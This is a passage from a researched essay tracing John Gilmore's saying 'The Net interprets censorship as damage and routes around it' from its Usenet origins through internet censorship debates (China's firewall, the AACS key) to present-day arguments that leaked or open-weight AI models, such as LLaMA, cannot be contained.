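# "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it": John Gilmore's saying and its use in arguments about AI

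## Where the saying came from and who said it

"The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it" is a saying from 1993 about computer networks. Most writers credit it to John Gilmore, an American programmer and civil-liberties activist who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The saying means that attempts to suppress a message on a network fail because the message reaches its readers by another path.

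People now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can copy them as files. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. Weights leak when they spread beyond the people the developer allowed to have them. The argument is that once the weights are public, through a release or a leak, no government or company can contain or regulate the model.

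Gilmore said he was originally talking about something much smaller, Usenet. In *John Gilmore*, a 2007 interview with Giganews, which sells access to Usenet, he said that the saying "came directly out of my Usenet experience."

### Gilmore and Usenet

Usenet was a network of discussion groups with no central computer, and it still exists in a reduced form. Each computer that stored messages or passed them on was a node. The person running a node arranged to exchange messages with the people running a few others, and the stream that one node received from another was a feed. A new message went first to the poster's local node, which copied it to its neighbours, which copied it to theirs, until it reached every node that carried the group. The network started as a link between Duke University and the University of North Carolina, with about two messages a day. By 1987 it had an estimated five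 thousand sites and about a thousand messages a day, according to American Heritage's *And Then There Was Usenet*.

Discussion took place in newsgroups, whose names began with a broad category, such as "rec" for recreation, "soc" for social matters or "talk" for controversy. Each administrator could refuse to carry a group, but those who ran the best-connected nodes, which made up the "backbone", had much more say because they decided which new groups would travel over the main links. Other users called them the Backbone Cabal. In the mid-1980s they reorganised all the group names, a change Usenet users remember as the Great Renaming.

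Gilmore was by then an experienced user who had been one of the first employees of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, and had learned much of what he knew about the Unix operating system from Usenet. He asked the backbone administrators for a group named rec.drugs and they turned him down. According to Giganews' *1987*, they also refused him talk.drugs, which he found completely unacceptable because the talk category was meant for free speech. Bumgarner, in *The Great Renaming FAQ*, lists the administrators' removal of net.flame, a group for quarrels, as another grievance.

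On 7 May 1987 Gilmore met two other administrators, Brian Reid and Gordon Moffett, at a barbecue restaurant in Mountain View, California. Reid belonged to the Cabal, but its members wanted to rename his recipe group and he disliked the new name. Living Internet's *Alt Hierarchy History* reprints Reid's account. Gilmore and Reid linked their home computers to each other and to the machine at Moffett's employer, Amdahl, and the three promised to pass one another all the messages in a new category, "alt". By the end of the month four alt groups were active, including alt.drugs. Reid also managed a node at the Digital Equipment Corporation and quietly added alt to the list of groups it carried.

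In 1988 the backbone administrator Gene Spafford declined to create a group named soc.sex, even though a vote on it had passed. Anyone could create an alt group, so Reid created alt.sex instead. He added alt.rock-n-roll the same day, saying that a network with groups on sex and drugs needed it. He threatened to remove alt.rock-n-roll if the wrong people took it over, but later realised that he couldn't have, because alt groups, he wrote, "were immortal and couldn't be killed by anyone".

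So when Gilmore spoke of routing around censorship, he had done it, with two friends and some phone lines. In the 2007 interview he described alt as "an escape hatch from the restraints imposed on the other newsgroups". (Giganews' history of alt gives this very remark to Reid, although the interview on the company's own website is with Gilmore. Quotations wander easily, which is worth keeping in mind for what follows.)

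In 1990 Gilmore founded EFF with Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and John Perry Barlow, a writer and former cattle rancher. EFF's *John Gilmore*, a short biography, also names him as a co-creator of the Cypherpunks, a mailing list that began in 1992 for people who wanted to protect privacy from governments and companies by spreading strong encryption. Kapor's phrase "Architecture is politics" summed up a view both groups held, that a network's design does much to determine how free its users are.

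### The article in Time

The saying reached a mass audience through Time magazine. Philip Elmer-DeWitt's *First Nation in Cyberspace*, in the issue of 6 December 1993, introduced the internet to readers who had mostly never used it. The article began with the Cold War and Paul Baran, a Rand Corporation researcher who in 1964 designed a network with no hub, so that military orders could still get through after a nuclear attack. Elmer-DeWitt wrote that because the internet descended from this design, "you couldn't destroy it if you tried". He estimated that 20 million people had some form of access to it.

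The saying appears well into the article, in a passage about newcomers to the internet. Commercial networks such as Prodigy, CompuServe and America Online had fewer than five million subscribers between them and were starting to open connections to the internet. Elmer-DeWitt warned that their customers might be shocked, because these family-oriented services censored messages they found offensive, whereas the internet "imposes no restrictions" and anybody could say anything. He acknowledged that local network managers had made sporadic attempts to "crack down on the raunchier discussion groups", and then quoted Gilmore, an "Internet pioneer", to explain why this had not worked. The next paragraph lists some of these groups, most of them in the alt category.

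The context is therefore quite close to Gilmore's own experience with administrators of individual nodes who declined to carry certain newsgroups. But Elmer-DeWitt had just told his readers about Baran and nuclear war, and he used "the Internet" to mean the whole network, including Usenet. Many readers therefore thought the saying described a military-grade property of the internet itself.

### Earlier appearances

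The saying appeared in print about three months before the Time article that is often taken to be its first printing. Garson O'Toole, who traces the history of well-known quotations, made the fullest search in Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2021), and this earlier printing is the earliest he found. Wikiquote cites the Time article, as does Gilmore's own website, toad.com, which lists the saying under "Things I've Said (That People Sometimes Remember)".

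The saying appears in *The Virtual Community* by Howard Rheingold, a critic who wrote some of the first influential descriptions of life online. The first printing is dated September 1993. Rheingold quoted Gilmore by name, in the wording that later became standard, while explaining that information can take many alternative routes when someone removes a node.

The saying then appeared several times within a few weeks. On 20 November Michael Sattler posted a version to a newsgroup for amateur radio operators, in a thread titled "CENSORSHIP WARNING". He did not attribute it to anyone. In his looser wording, the net "considers" censorship as damage and "tends to" route around it. He opened with "Remember", as if his readers had heard the saying before. On 29 November the trade magazine InformationWeek printed the saying with Gilmore's name; O'Toole (2021), in *Quote*, a message to the American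 Dialect Society's mailing list, takes this date from the *Yale Book of Quotations*. On 3 December Denny Thomas quoted the saying with Gilmore's name in a post to a newsgroup for audio professionals, in a thread about running cable through conduit.

Thomas's post predates the cover date of the Time issue but may have been written after the issue went on sale. Weekly magazines often go on sale before their cover date, and this one did. *Internet Quotation Appendix* (Reagle, 2002) reports, with Gilmore's confirmation, that the software developer Russell Nelson emailed Gilmore on 5 December to congratulate him on the "great quote of you in Time magazine". If Nelson had read the issue by the 5th, Thomas could perhaps have read it by the 3rd. Rheingold, Sattler and InformationWeek are therefore better evidence that the saying was circulating before Time printed it, and Rheingold alone would be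 enough to show this.

Elmer-DeWitt may have found the saying in Rheingold's book. He quotes from *The Virtual Community* in his last paragraph, and his wording of the saying matches Rheingold's exactly. He could also have got it from Gilmore directly, since Time had a reporter working on the article in San Francisco, Gilmore's home area. Nothing on record shows which. Since he may have taken it from the book, the book and the magazine should not count as two independent sources for what Gilmore said.

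The wording kept changing after Time printed it. Nelson, who had just read the magazine, recalled the net treating censorship as "a defect". On 10 December Robert McMillin posted the sentence with "Internet" in place of "Net". In January 1994 Barlow (1994), in *Keynote Address Winter 1994 USENIX Conference*, told Unix programmers that, in Gilmore's words, the internet "deals with censorship as a malfunction", and he used "malfunction" again in a 1996 essay on online pornography. Gilmore said "treats" instead of "interprets" when he repeated the saying in 2007. Only the change from "Net" to "Internet" affects the meaning much. In 1993 "the Net" could loosely include Usenet, which also ran over ordinary phone lines, while "the Internet" is a different and larger thing.

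### Whether Gilmore said it

No one has found a speech, post or article by Gilmore from 1993 or earlier that contains the saying, only other people's reports that he said it. Gilmore told Joseph Reagle, who was collecting internet quotations at MIT, "I have never found where I first said this," but added that everyone believed it was him and that he believed so too. He asked to hear of any appearance from before March 1994, so he had evidently lost track even of the Time article. In February 1997, Judith Lewis wrote in LA Weekly that he had "allegedly" coined the saying, "though even he can't remember where".

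The only serious challenge to the attribution came from Rheingold, its earliest witness. In July 2021, after O'Toole published his findings, Rheingold replied on Twitter that he had quoted Gilmore, "but he later denied being the source". O'Toole pointed out that toad.com now lists the saying among Gilmore's own. Rheingold agreed that the site was Gilmore's and, when asked, said he had no citation for the denial.

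Stanton McCandlish, who had worked at EFF for about a decade, then joined the discussion on the mailing list. In a message that O'Toole quoted in full, he recalled that EFF often repeated the saying and that Gilmore never denied originating it during that time. These are conflicting recollections, and McCandlish can only speak for the years he was there. But it would have been odd for Gilmore not to tell the staff of his own organisation that the saying wasn't his while they were printing his name under it.

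Gilmore's statements on the record, to Reagle by 2002, to Giganews in 2007, and on his website, all support his having said it. Barlow's keynote is also some evidence. Barlow, who had founded EFF with Gilmore, credited the saying to him and remarked that Gilmore might be in the room. Rheingold may have once heard Gilmore say he couldn't find where he had said it, and over the years come to remember this as a denial, though that is a guess. Quote Investigator concludes that Gilmore deserves the credit, and this seems right. It is still uncertain when and where he said it, and whether the wording is his or was tidied by the first person to write it down.

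### The free-speech campaigns of 1993 to 1996

The saying spread among people who opposed government controls on technology. In his 1994 keynote, Barlow complained of bills in Congress that would require a switch in television set-top boxes to block violent programmes. He also said that the government's limits on exporting encryption software, which people could already download from sites all over the world, were like trying to embargo the wind. That April, Rheingold repeated the saying in The Observer, a London newspaper, to argue that censoring the net was not only morally misguided but "becoming technically impossible".

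The largest fight was over the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to put indecent material online where minors could see it. Congress passed it on 1 February 1996, and President Clinton signed it on 8 February. According to EFF (2007), thousands of websites turned their backgrounds black in protest, and EFF's blue ribbon campaign spread to millions more. On the day of the signing, Barlow issued *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* from Davos, which told governments that they had no means of enforcement worth fearing. About twelve years later, the security expert Schneier quoted Gilmore's claim that the net "interprets censorship as damage" in *Internet Censorship* and added, "and we believed him".

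The activists who opposed the Communications Decency Act did not behave as though they entirely believed the saying. If the net would route around the Act anyway, they had little reason to spend money on lawyers, yet the Electronic Frontier Foundation went to court as both plaintiff and co-counsel. A panel of three federal judges blocked enforcement in June 1996, and the Supreme Court struck down the Act's indecency provisions a year later. The courts relied on the First Amendment, which protects people only in the United States.

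By then the saying had become a cliché, according to the legal scholar James Boyle. His *Foucault in Cyberspace* (1997) placed it first in what he called the "Internet Holy Trinity", three slogans that enthusiasts recited to show that states could not regulate the internet. The second was Barlow's remark that in cyberspace the First Amendment is a local ordinance, and the third was "Information wants to be free", from the writer Stewart Brand. Boyle had some sympathy with all three and thought Gilmore's was technically accurate, but he complained that people who repeated them had stopped paying attention to what states could still do, such as enlisting private companies as enforcers or having controls built into the technology. He warned that a free-speech tradition that relies on being physically out of states' reach is in a weak position if states can reach it after all.

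## What the saying means, and how far it held for the internet

People use Gilmore's saying to describe three things: Usenet nodes collected the same messages from several neighbours, the internet sends data around broken equipment, and people repost material that somebody is trying to suppress. Gilmore has connected the saying with each of these, but they do not defeat the same kinds of censorship.

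### Usenet, packet routing and people

Gilmore explained the Usenet version in his 2007 interview with Giganews. Suppose a node has three feeds, and the administrator at the other end of one feed removes articles he dislikes. The missing articles still arrive through the other two. Nobody has to notice the censorship, because the node already takes any articles it can get from all three. Gilmore said that "damage and censorship look just the same," since the same thing happens when a feed drops articles because a disk has filled up or the power has failed.

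A computer sending a message over the internet splits it into packets, labels each with its destination, and sends them to routers, which pass them on towards that destination. If a cable breaks or a router fails, the neighbouring routers send the packets another way. But a router can also censor selectively, discarding only the packets its owner objects to. It still responds to its neighbours and carries all other traffic, so they keep using it.

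Gilmore concedes the point on his own website, in a passage that Quote Investigator reprints. He writes that the saying is "also a reference" to packet routing, but that the routing protocols "don't redirect around selective censorship", although they do recover if someone shuts down a whole node to censor it. So internet routing does not treat most censorship as damage.

On the same web page he says that the meaning "has grown through the years". He thinks the saying is truer than ever if the Net includes the people who use the machines. In his view, internet users have proved it right by "personally and publicly replicating information that is threatened with destruction or censorship". This kind of copying can get past selective censorship, because someone who finds a page gone can repost it elsewhere. But somebody has to notice, have a copy and care enough to act, whereas Usenet's software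 made this unnecessary.

People who quote Gilmore tend to leave out his concession about packet routing. OpenNet Initiative's *WikiLeaks* (2010), a column whose writer called the saying a "consoling mantra", quotes his remarks on Usenet and on people copying one after the other, omitting the sentences on routing that separate them in the original.

### When extra paths help

Some invented numbers illustrate why three feeds protected a node so well, and when they would have given no protection. Suppose each feed independently drops a particular article with probability 0.5. The node misses the article only if all three feeds drop it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one in eight. A fourth feed would halve this, and ten feeds would reduce it to about one in a thousand.

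Now suppose that all three feeds reach the node through a single gateway. If the gateway's operator blocks the article, the node misses it however many feeds it has. If each of *n* feeds drops the article with probability *p*, and the gateway blocks it with probability *g*, the node misses it with probability *g* + (1 − *g*)*p*ⁿ. Adding feeds lowers this probability towards *g*, but never below it.

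Paul Baran, the RAND researcher who appeared in the Time article, had stated the condition decades earlier. In *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962), he advised planners to add spare capacity so that whatever disrupts one part is more or less "statistically independent" of what disrupts the others. If they fully succeed, he wrote, there can be "an exponential payoff for a linear increase of added elements". An authority that controls every path removes that independence, because all the paths then fail together for the same reason.

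Usenet itself had not always met this condition. The backbone administrators made decisions jointly, and when they refused Gilmore's drugs group, he and his friends had to get around them by setting up new links that the backbone did not control.

Independent paths also help only if a copy survives somewhere and somebody is willing to pass it on. In *Infrastructures of Censorship and Lessons from Copyright Resistance*, written at Princeton in 2011, Wendy Seltzer doubted that unpopular material could count on this. Plenty of people want to share a new film, but she wrote of political dissent that "if it sustained mass interest, it might not be in dissent", so it may not find enough people to carry it.

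### The nuclear-war story

Time had traced the internet back to Baran's plan for a network that could survive a nuclear attack. In his work at RAND, Baran did aim to design such a network, one that would let several hundred stations keep communicating "after an enemy attack" (*On Distributed Communications*, 1964). He simulated attacks on a grid of 324 nodes, and counted a station as surviving only if it could still reach the largest remaining group. About three times the minimum number of links was enough to keep nearly all the undamaged stations connected, even under very heavy attack, though the network deteriorated quickly past a certain level of damage.

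*Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997), written by people who built the internet, calls it a "false rumor" that the ARPANET, the American defence research network from which the internet grew, had anything to do with resisting nuclear war. It says a major motive was to let researchers use expensive computers in other places. The engineer who planned the ARPANET was at a 1967 conference to present his own plan when a British researcher told him about the RAND work. Nobody is better placed than the builders to describe their own motives. They also acknowledge that the later work of joining separate networks together did emphasise surviving the loss of large parts of them, so Time's story exaggerated a real connection.

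Popular accounts exaggerated the Net's connection to nuclear war. Two years after Time, American Heritage (1995) said that the Net owed its existence partly to preparations for nuclear holocaust. Even Baran's exact purpose is in some dispute. In *Nuclear survivability*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, Bellovin (2005) quotes Willis Ware, then a manager at RAND, as saying that the work was meant to provide only a minimal one-way system "to get out the go-code". Bellovin adds that Baran saw it somewhat differently.

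Gilmore claimed much less than Time did. He told Giganews that Baran's work was "one of the thought-experiments that eventually led to the Internet" and that it used strategies similar to Usenet's. Even if the nuclear story were entirely true, it would give the saying little support, because the attacks Baran simulated destroyed nodes and links, while a censor usually leaves the node running and has it refuse certain messages.

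### The disc key of 2007

One of the best-documented successes in preserving threatened material by copying it came in the spring of 2007. The material was a sixteen-byte number, a key to AACS, the copy protection on HD-DVD and Blu-ray discs. Anyone with the key and a suitable program could unlock the video on most discs then in existence. The key had been on a few websites for months when the body that licensed AACS began sending letters demanding its removal, according to *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* on CITP Blog, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

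One letter went to Digg, a site where users recommended web pages to each other. Digg's managers consulted their lawyers and started deleting the entries, but the users revolted, according to CITP Blog's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key*. The managers then announced that they would stop deleting the key and accept the consequences. Smalley (2007) reported in *AACS group will fight bloggers* that thousands of websites had published the key.

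*HD-DVD Processing Keys Getting Some Late Play*, a 2007 blog post from the first days of the revolt, counts almost 36,000 Google results for the key and says that most people hadn't known about it until the licensing body went after Digg. The post also reproduces a demand letter that Google had received in April. A 2007 student project at Stanford University put the number of results at more than 1,240,000. Google's totals are rough, and many of those pages may have repeated one another. But even a few thousand sites with different owners were far too many for lawyers to handle one letter at a time.

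The key was easy to keep in circulation because it fitted on a single line, it was on many unrelated sites, and the letters had given thousands of people a reason to post it. But the licensing body had already issued new keys before it wrote to Digg, so even if people kept copying the old one for ever, they couldn't make the film industry go on using it.

People can also make a new path when a government closes the usual ones. When the Egyptian authorities cut off internet access in January 2011, Lebkowsky thought of Gilmore's saying. *Routing around suppression* quotes a report from The Atlantic that many Egyptians were getting back online by telephoning internet providers abroad. International calls were not possible from most homes, so many people had to connect through a mobile phone. The report gives no figure for how many succeeded, but it was probably a small part of the population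 because connecting this way was difficult.

### Governments and local companies

In *Who Controls the Internet?*, the law professors Goldsmith and Wu (2006) made the best-known case against the saying's optimism. They argued that governments did not need to control the whole network or catch a publisher on the other side of the world, because they could put pressure on local intermediaries. These are the companies within a government's territory that users depend on, such as internet providers, search engines and credit card companies.

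Their leading example was Yahoo. French law forbids offering Nazi goods for sale, and in 2000 Yahoo's California-based auction site listed some. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007), another law professor's review of the book, summarises what followed. Yahoo told a French court that it could not hide the goods from French users without taking them offline for everybody. The judge ordered it to take "all necessary measures" anyway. Yahoo, which had property in France that the court could seize, withdrew the auctions. Within a few years, commercial services could identify a user's country with up to 99 percent accuracy, so Yahoo's excuse would have been harder to make.

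Movius (2007), another reviewer, thought the Yahoo case was a poor example of an internet with national borders, because Yahoo removed the items worldwide, including for Americans who could legally buy them. She is right about the borders, but the case hardly supports the saying either if a French court can decide what people in America see.

Goldsmith and Wu also described Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea, six miles from the British coast. In 1999 its occupants tried to make it a haven for companies that wanted to keep their data away from governments. It failed partly because it depended on other companies that governments could still reach, and those companies would not work with businesses based there.

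Music sharing is a more mixed case. Record companies sued Napster, which kept a central directory of its users' files, and won. The next programs spread the directory among the users' own computers, and the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, one of the companies behind them, for encouraging infringement. Seltzer points out that Grokster's program could keep working after the company closed. Each lawsuit targeted a chokepoint, a place that traffic or services must pass through and where someone can therefore control them, and each new generation of software had less of one. In 2003, while still fighting the software companies, the record companies also began suing individual users. They eventually filed complaints against more than 30,000 people, a slow process that often targeted the wrong person. Seltzer judged copyright enforcement "often ineffective at thwarting infringement, but not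 ineffectual". Enforcement pushed sharing from large services to smaller ones, which lasted longer but reached fewer people.

Kerr found the book persuasive against the utopians of the 1990s but otherwise rather selective. He offered nine examples in which the law had failed online. Among them, about two-thirds of all email was spam, Americans were spending some $6 billion on illegal gambling sites, and file sharing was still very common despite the lawsuits. Mueller (2006), in *The New Cyber-Conservatism*, went further and accused Goldsmith and Wu of "premature triumphalism" on behalf of the nation-state. Kerr thought the law's success online depends on whom it targets, how much compliance it needs, who is ahead technically at the time, and how expensive and politically difficult enforcement is. Companies are easier to control than individuals, and casual users are easier to control than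 determined ones.

### China's filtering

China has tested the saying on the largest scale. Its government has run a filtering system, the Great Firewall, since the late 1990s. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a 2026 paper by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, reviews the research on how it works. The system detects banned words and site names, then breaks the connection or gives the user's computer a false address for the site. A 2011 study found that most of the filtering took place at the national border. The border is the gateway from the illustration above, because every route from a user in Beijing to a foreign website crosses it. Inside the country, companies such as the owner of the messaging app WeChat filter what their users write.

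A user can get past the firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which carries traffic through an encrypted connection to a computer abroad. Margaret Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, reported that only around 3–5% of urban residents in China said they used one. If the saying were a good guide, one would expect most people who wanted foreign news to use a VPN.

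Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, explains this by comparing censorship to a tax. The government mostly reserves threats for journalists, activists and others with a large audience. For everybody else it makes some information slower, more expensive or more difficult to get, which she calls friction. It also floods social media with distractions, which she and her colleagues estimate at about 448 million posts a year. People with little time and no special interest in politics then read something else. Many do not notice the censorship because a blocked page looks much like a technical fault, and this resemblance between censorship and damage helps the censor.

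Her book *Censored* includes a 2015 survey of urban residents. Sixty percent had used the internet, and about half of those knew that the firewall existed and could be bypassed. Five percent of the whole sample, or roughly one in six of those who knew this, had ever bypassed it. Most of the others who knew said that they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much trouble, and very few mentioned fear.

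People might hide their VPN use from a survey, but Roberts found a similar pattern on Twitter, which China blocks and Hong Kong at the time did not. About as many regular users posted from the mainland as from Hong Kong, although the mainland had around a hundred times as many people online. Some of the difference in the rate of Twitter use must come from the popularity of Chinese alternatives. Roberts counts that popularity as part of the explanation, because the government can censor those services.

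Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether free access to foreign news would lead people to read it. They studied about 1,400 university students in Beijing and gave two-thirds of them free tools for getting past the firewall for 18 months. The detailed figures are in a Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* Of the students who received only the tools, fewer than 5% used them to read foreign news. Others also got newsletters about foreign sites and quizzes with small cash prizes during the first four months. Their reading of the New York Times in Chinese rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped. The students had underestimated what they were missing, rather than being indifferent by nature.

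Chen and Yang also measured how far the news spread. When a student who actively read foreign sites knew about a sensitive event, a roommate who did not read them was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. The effect was real but modest, and in a simple model that included it, censorship could survive even if many citizens gained free access. The people who posted the disc key in 2007 wanted the whole world to have it, but forbidden news in Beijing often did not spread even between roommates.

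Kerr thought in 2007 that China's system would fail if millions of people could get round it or ignore it. Five percent of the country's urban population is tens of millions, but the firewall kept most of the public away from blocked sites.

### The people who get through

Goldsmith and Wu accepted that skilled users could evade China's controls, but argued that "governmental controls need not be perfect to be effective". Movius thought Goldsmith and Wu had passed over these users too quickly, since such users may be the ones who change the balance of power.

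Roberts's research gives this objection some support. When the government blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, use of Instagram from the mainland fell. But she and William Hobbs believe that the block also led to millions of VPN downloads. According to *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, from APARC, Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, many of these people had wanted pictures of pop stars and soon moved on to banned political sites. VPN downloads also jumped after the chemical explosion in Tianjin in 2015. Roberts told Sarah Chen (2020), in the interview *Molly Roberts on Censored*, that evasion had risen again with Covid-19. Friction deters people who can do without the information, so it works less well in an emergency, when they need it.

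Determined users have kept finding ways through the firewall since then. The research that Ablove and colleagues review describes a long contest in which the firewall's operators have blocked one evasion service after another, and a 2023 study describes a new system aimed at fully encrypted traffic. The government would have little reason to keep adding blocks if nobody was getting out. The blocking probably also means that getting out takes more skill or patience than it used to, which limits how many people do it.

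How much these users matter depends on the censor's goal. A government that wants to keep most of its citizens from reading a foreign newspaper can tolerate tens of millions who read it anyway. If the censor wants to keep a sixteen-byte key or an AI model's weights from everyone, one determined person with a copy may be enough to defeat the effort.

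## The argument that released or leaked AI models cannot be contained

Writers who argue that nobody can contain an AI model once its weights are public seldom quote Gilmore. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might avoid the European Union's AI Act, does open with a version of his saying adapted by the legal scholar Julie Cohen: "Power interprets regulation as damage, and routes around it". Cohen's version is about powerful organisations getting around the law, which has little to do with copying weights.

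Alec Muffett, a British security engineer, comes closest to applying the original idea to AI models, though he does not mention Gilmore. In *“Seeds of the Internet” and “Knowledge as Infrastructure”*, he recalls the optimism of the generation that grew up with Usenet and complains that gatekeepers have since taken over much of the internet. He thinks of a large language model as a compressed, slightly blurred copy of the world's text. People could download one over BitTorrent, a system in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another's computers, and he thinks this leaves "very little opportunity for state censorship".

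### How its supporters put it

Muffett made a fuller case in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, a reply to a report that advised AI developers to keep their weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access to them. He called this advice "great infosec policy" but useless for something as big as a leading AI model. He had seen three earlier efforts fail to control the Unix operating system's source code, cryptography, and copied music and films.

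Muffett's longest example is Unix. The telephone company AT&T owned Unix and gave universities the source code under severe legal restrictions, which people largely ignored. They passed copies around privately for about twenty years. Then Linux, a free alternative, became good enough to replace Unix, and most commercial versions of Unix died out. Muffett concludes that companies relying on politicians and lawyers to protect their technological lead will lose it.

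In this story, competition weakened AT&T's control more than copying did. Muffett says that the people who hoarded Unix code gained "soft power and influence" from having it, which would hardly have happened if everyone had a copy. Some copies got out despite the restrictions, but the restrictions kept the code scarce until somebody wrote a substitute. If AI follows the same course, closed models will lose their importance because other developers publish models that are about as good, whether or not anyone steals the originals.

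The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen made this argument about Meta's LLaMA model: "Open source is forever" (quoted in Muffett, *Michael Nielsen*). He recalled a flyer on a San Francisco street pole with a QR code that let passers-by download the model's weights.

Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China*, a 2026 statement from an American group that lobbies for cryptocurrency, makes a more political case. Coin Center argues from the failure of the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government project to offer people encryption that officials could unlock. Criminals and hostile states were never going to use it, and strong encryption was already spreading. Coin Center sees open AI, encryption and cryptocurrency as one fight over whether lawful technology may exist "without a government-accessible chokepoint". It accepts that such technology will help criminals as well as dissidents, and wants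 governments to punish bad conduct instead of "hopelessly" trying to prevent it by controlling everyone's tools.

Ordinary users make much the same argument. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, found that some thought companies were publishing weights partly to get ahead of the law, since "enforcement becomes pointless" afterwards. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in November 2026, Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI, writes that "no one can stop you" from downloading a model from a website like Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. That is too strong, because a government can block a website or pressure its owner. A 2025 column quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source Advocate Argues DeepSeek is 'a Movement'* makes the more careful claim that someone could stop Hugging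 Face, but not the communities of developers that have formed around it.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

LLaMA is still the standard example of a leaked AI model, though its technology is now mainly of historical interest. Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered the model on 24 February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The company approved applicants case by case. LLaMA came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters, or weights. It matched or beat some much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.

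About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that the link spread quickly. One person filed a request on GitHub, a site for sharing software, asking Meta to add the torrent link to its own page there. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the company's way of releasing the model. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", with a model still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious person who looked for it.

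Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. According to a note on GitHub's copy of a letter from Meta (2023), dated 20 March, GitHub applied the request to a whole network of 403 repositories, or project folders, because Meta had alleged that most of them infringed its rights in the same way. Unlike in the disc key case, one letter was enough for all of them, but only because they were all on one company's site. GitHub could not remove the torrents or the copies that people had already saved.

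Developers also began altering the model at once. Schneier wrote in *Open-Source LLMs* that researchers and programmers had soon made such models small enough to run on a laptop.

Meta later published the weights of LLaMA's successors openly. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) reports that by October 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was arguing that open models were safer than closed ones. It is unclear how far the leak pushed Meta towards openness. Meta's licence still prohibited certain uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission. An anonymous user could ignore these terms fairly safely, but a large company with lawyers and property could not.

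### Copying and recall

The argument that runs through these statements has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Weights are files, and files copy perfectly.
2. Once independent people hold copies, recall is impossible.
3. Those people can run and alter the model without anyone's permission.
4. Regulation is therefore futile.

It is hard to dispute that weights that are already public can be copied and cannot be recalled. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued against licences for AI developers in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He wrote that models are "literally, just a bunch of numbers", which people can pass to all their friends for free. People with quite different politics agree with him on this point. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes the open release of weights as "irreversible".

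A closed model that has not leaked is different, because nobody outside the company has a copy to pass on. Howard thinks this matters little in the long run, since blackmail, bribery and theft would get the weights out. That might happen, but the LLaMA leak is weak evidence for it, because Meta had sent the weights to many outside researchers, any of whom could have leaked them. A company that keeps every copy on its own machines has far fewer people who could leak the weights.

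But a closed model's developer can lose part of its lead even if no files leak. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to Gupta, Anthropic told a Senate committee in June 2026 that the Qwen lab of the Chinese company Alibaba had run 28.8 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through roughly 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Other developers also catch up by doing their own research. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones and says this gap has lasted for several years. Keeping weights secret therefore seems to gain a developer some months, much less than AT&T got.

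### Running and altering the model

Anyone can store weights on a disk, but running the model takes a computer with enough memory to hold them. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, took up 130 gigabytes (GB). Users can round the numbers off until each needs only about half a byte, which reduces the file to 32.5 GB with some loss of quality. A well-equipped home computer can hold that much in memory.

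Current open-weight models can be far larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The same arithmetic gives these sizes:

| Model | Parameters | At 2 bytes each | At half a byte each |
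|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, largest version (2023) | 65 billion | 130 GB | 32.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 335.5 GB |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

These figures cover only the weights, and running a model takes some further memory. A person could store the compressed version of Kimi K3 on an ordinary two-terabyte disk, but no normal home computer has enough memory to run it at a useful speed. Thousands of people can therefore preserve the weights of the largest models, which is enough to defeat a recall, but most of them would have to rent machines to run the models.

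Most people who use open-weight models may never download one. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. These customers no longer depend on a single American developer, but they still depend on whoever runs the servers.

People who have a model's weights can retrain it and remove the safeguards its developer built in, but they cannot easily build its successor. Nobel and his co-authors argue that a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have turned Llama 2 into the much better Llama 3, because Meta had not released the training data. This weakens Muffett's comparison with Unix. A programmer who read the Unix source code could see how the system worked and write a better one, whereas someone with only the weights can adjust a model but has to wait for its developer or a rival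 to produce the next one.

### Whether regulation is futile

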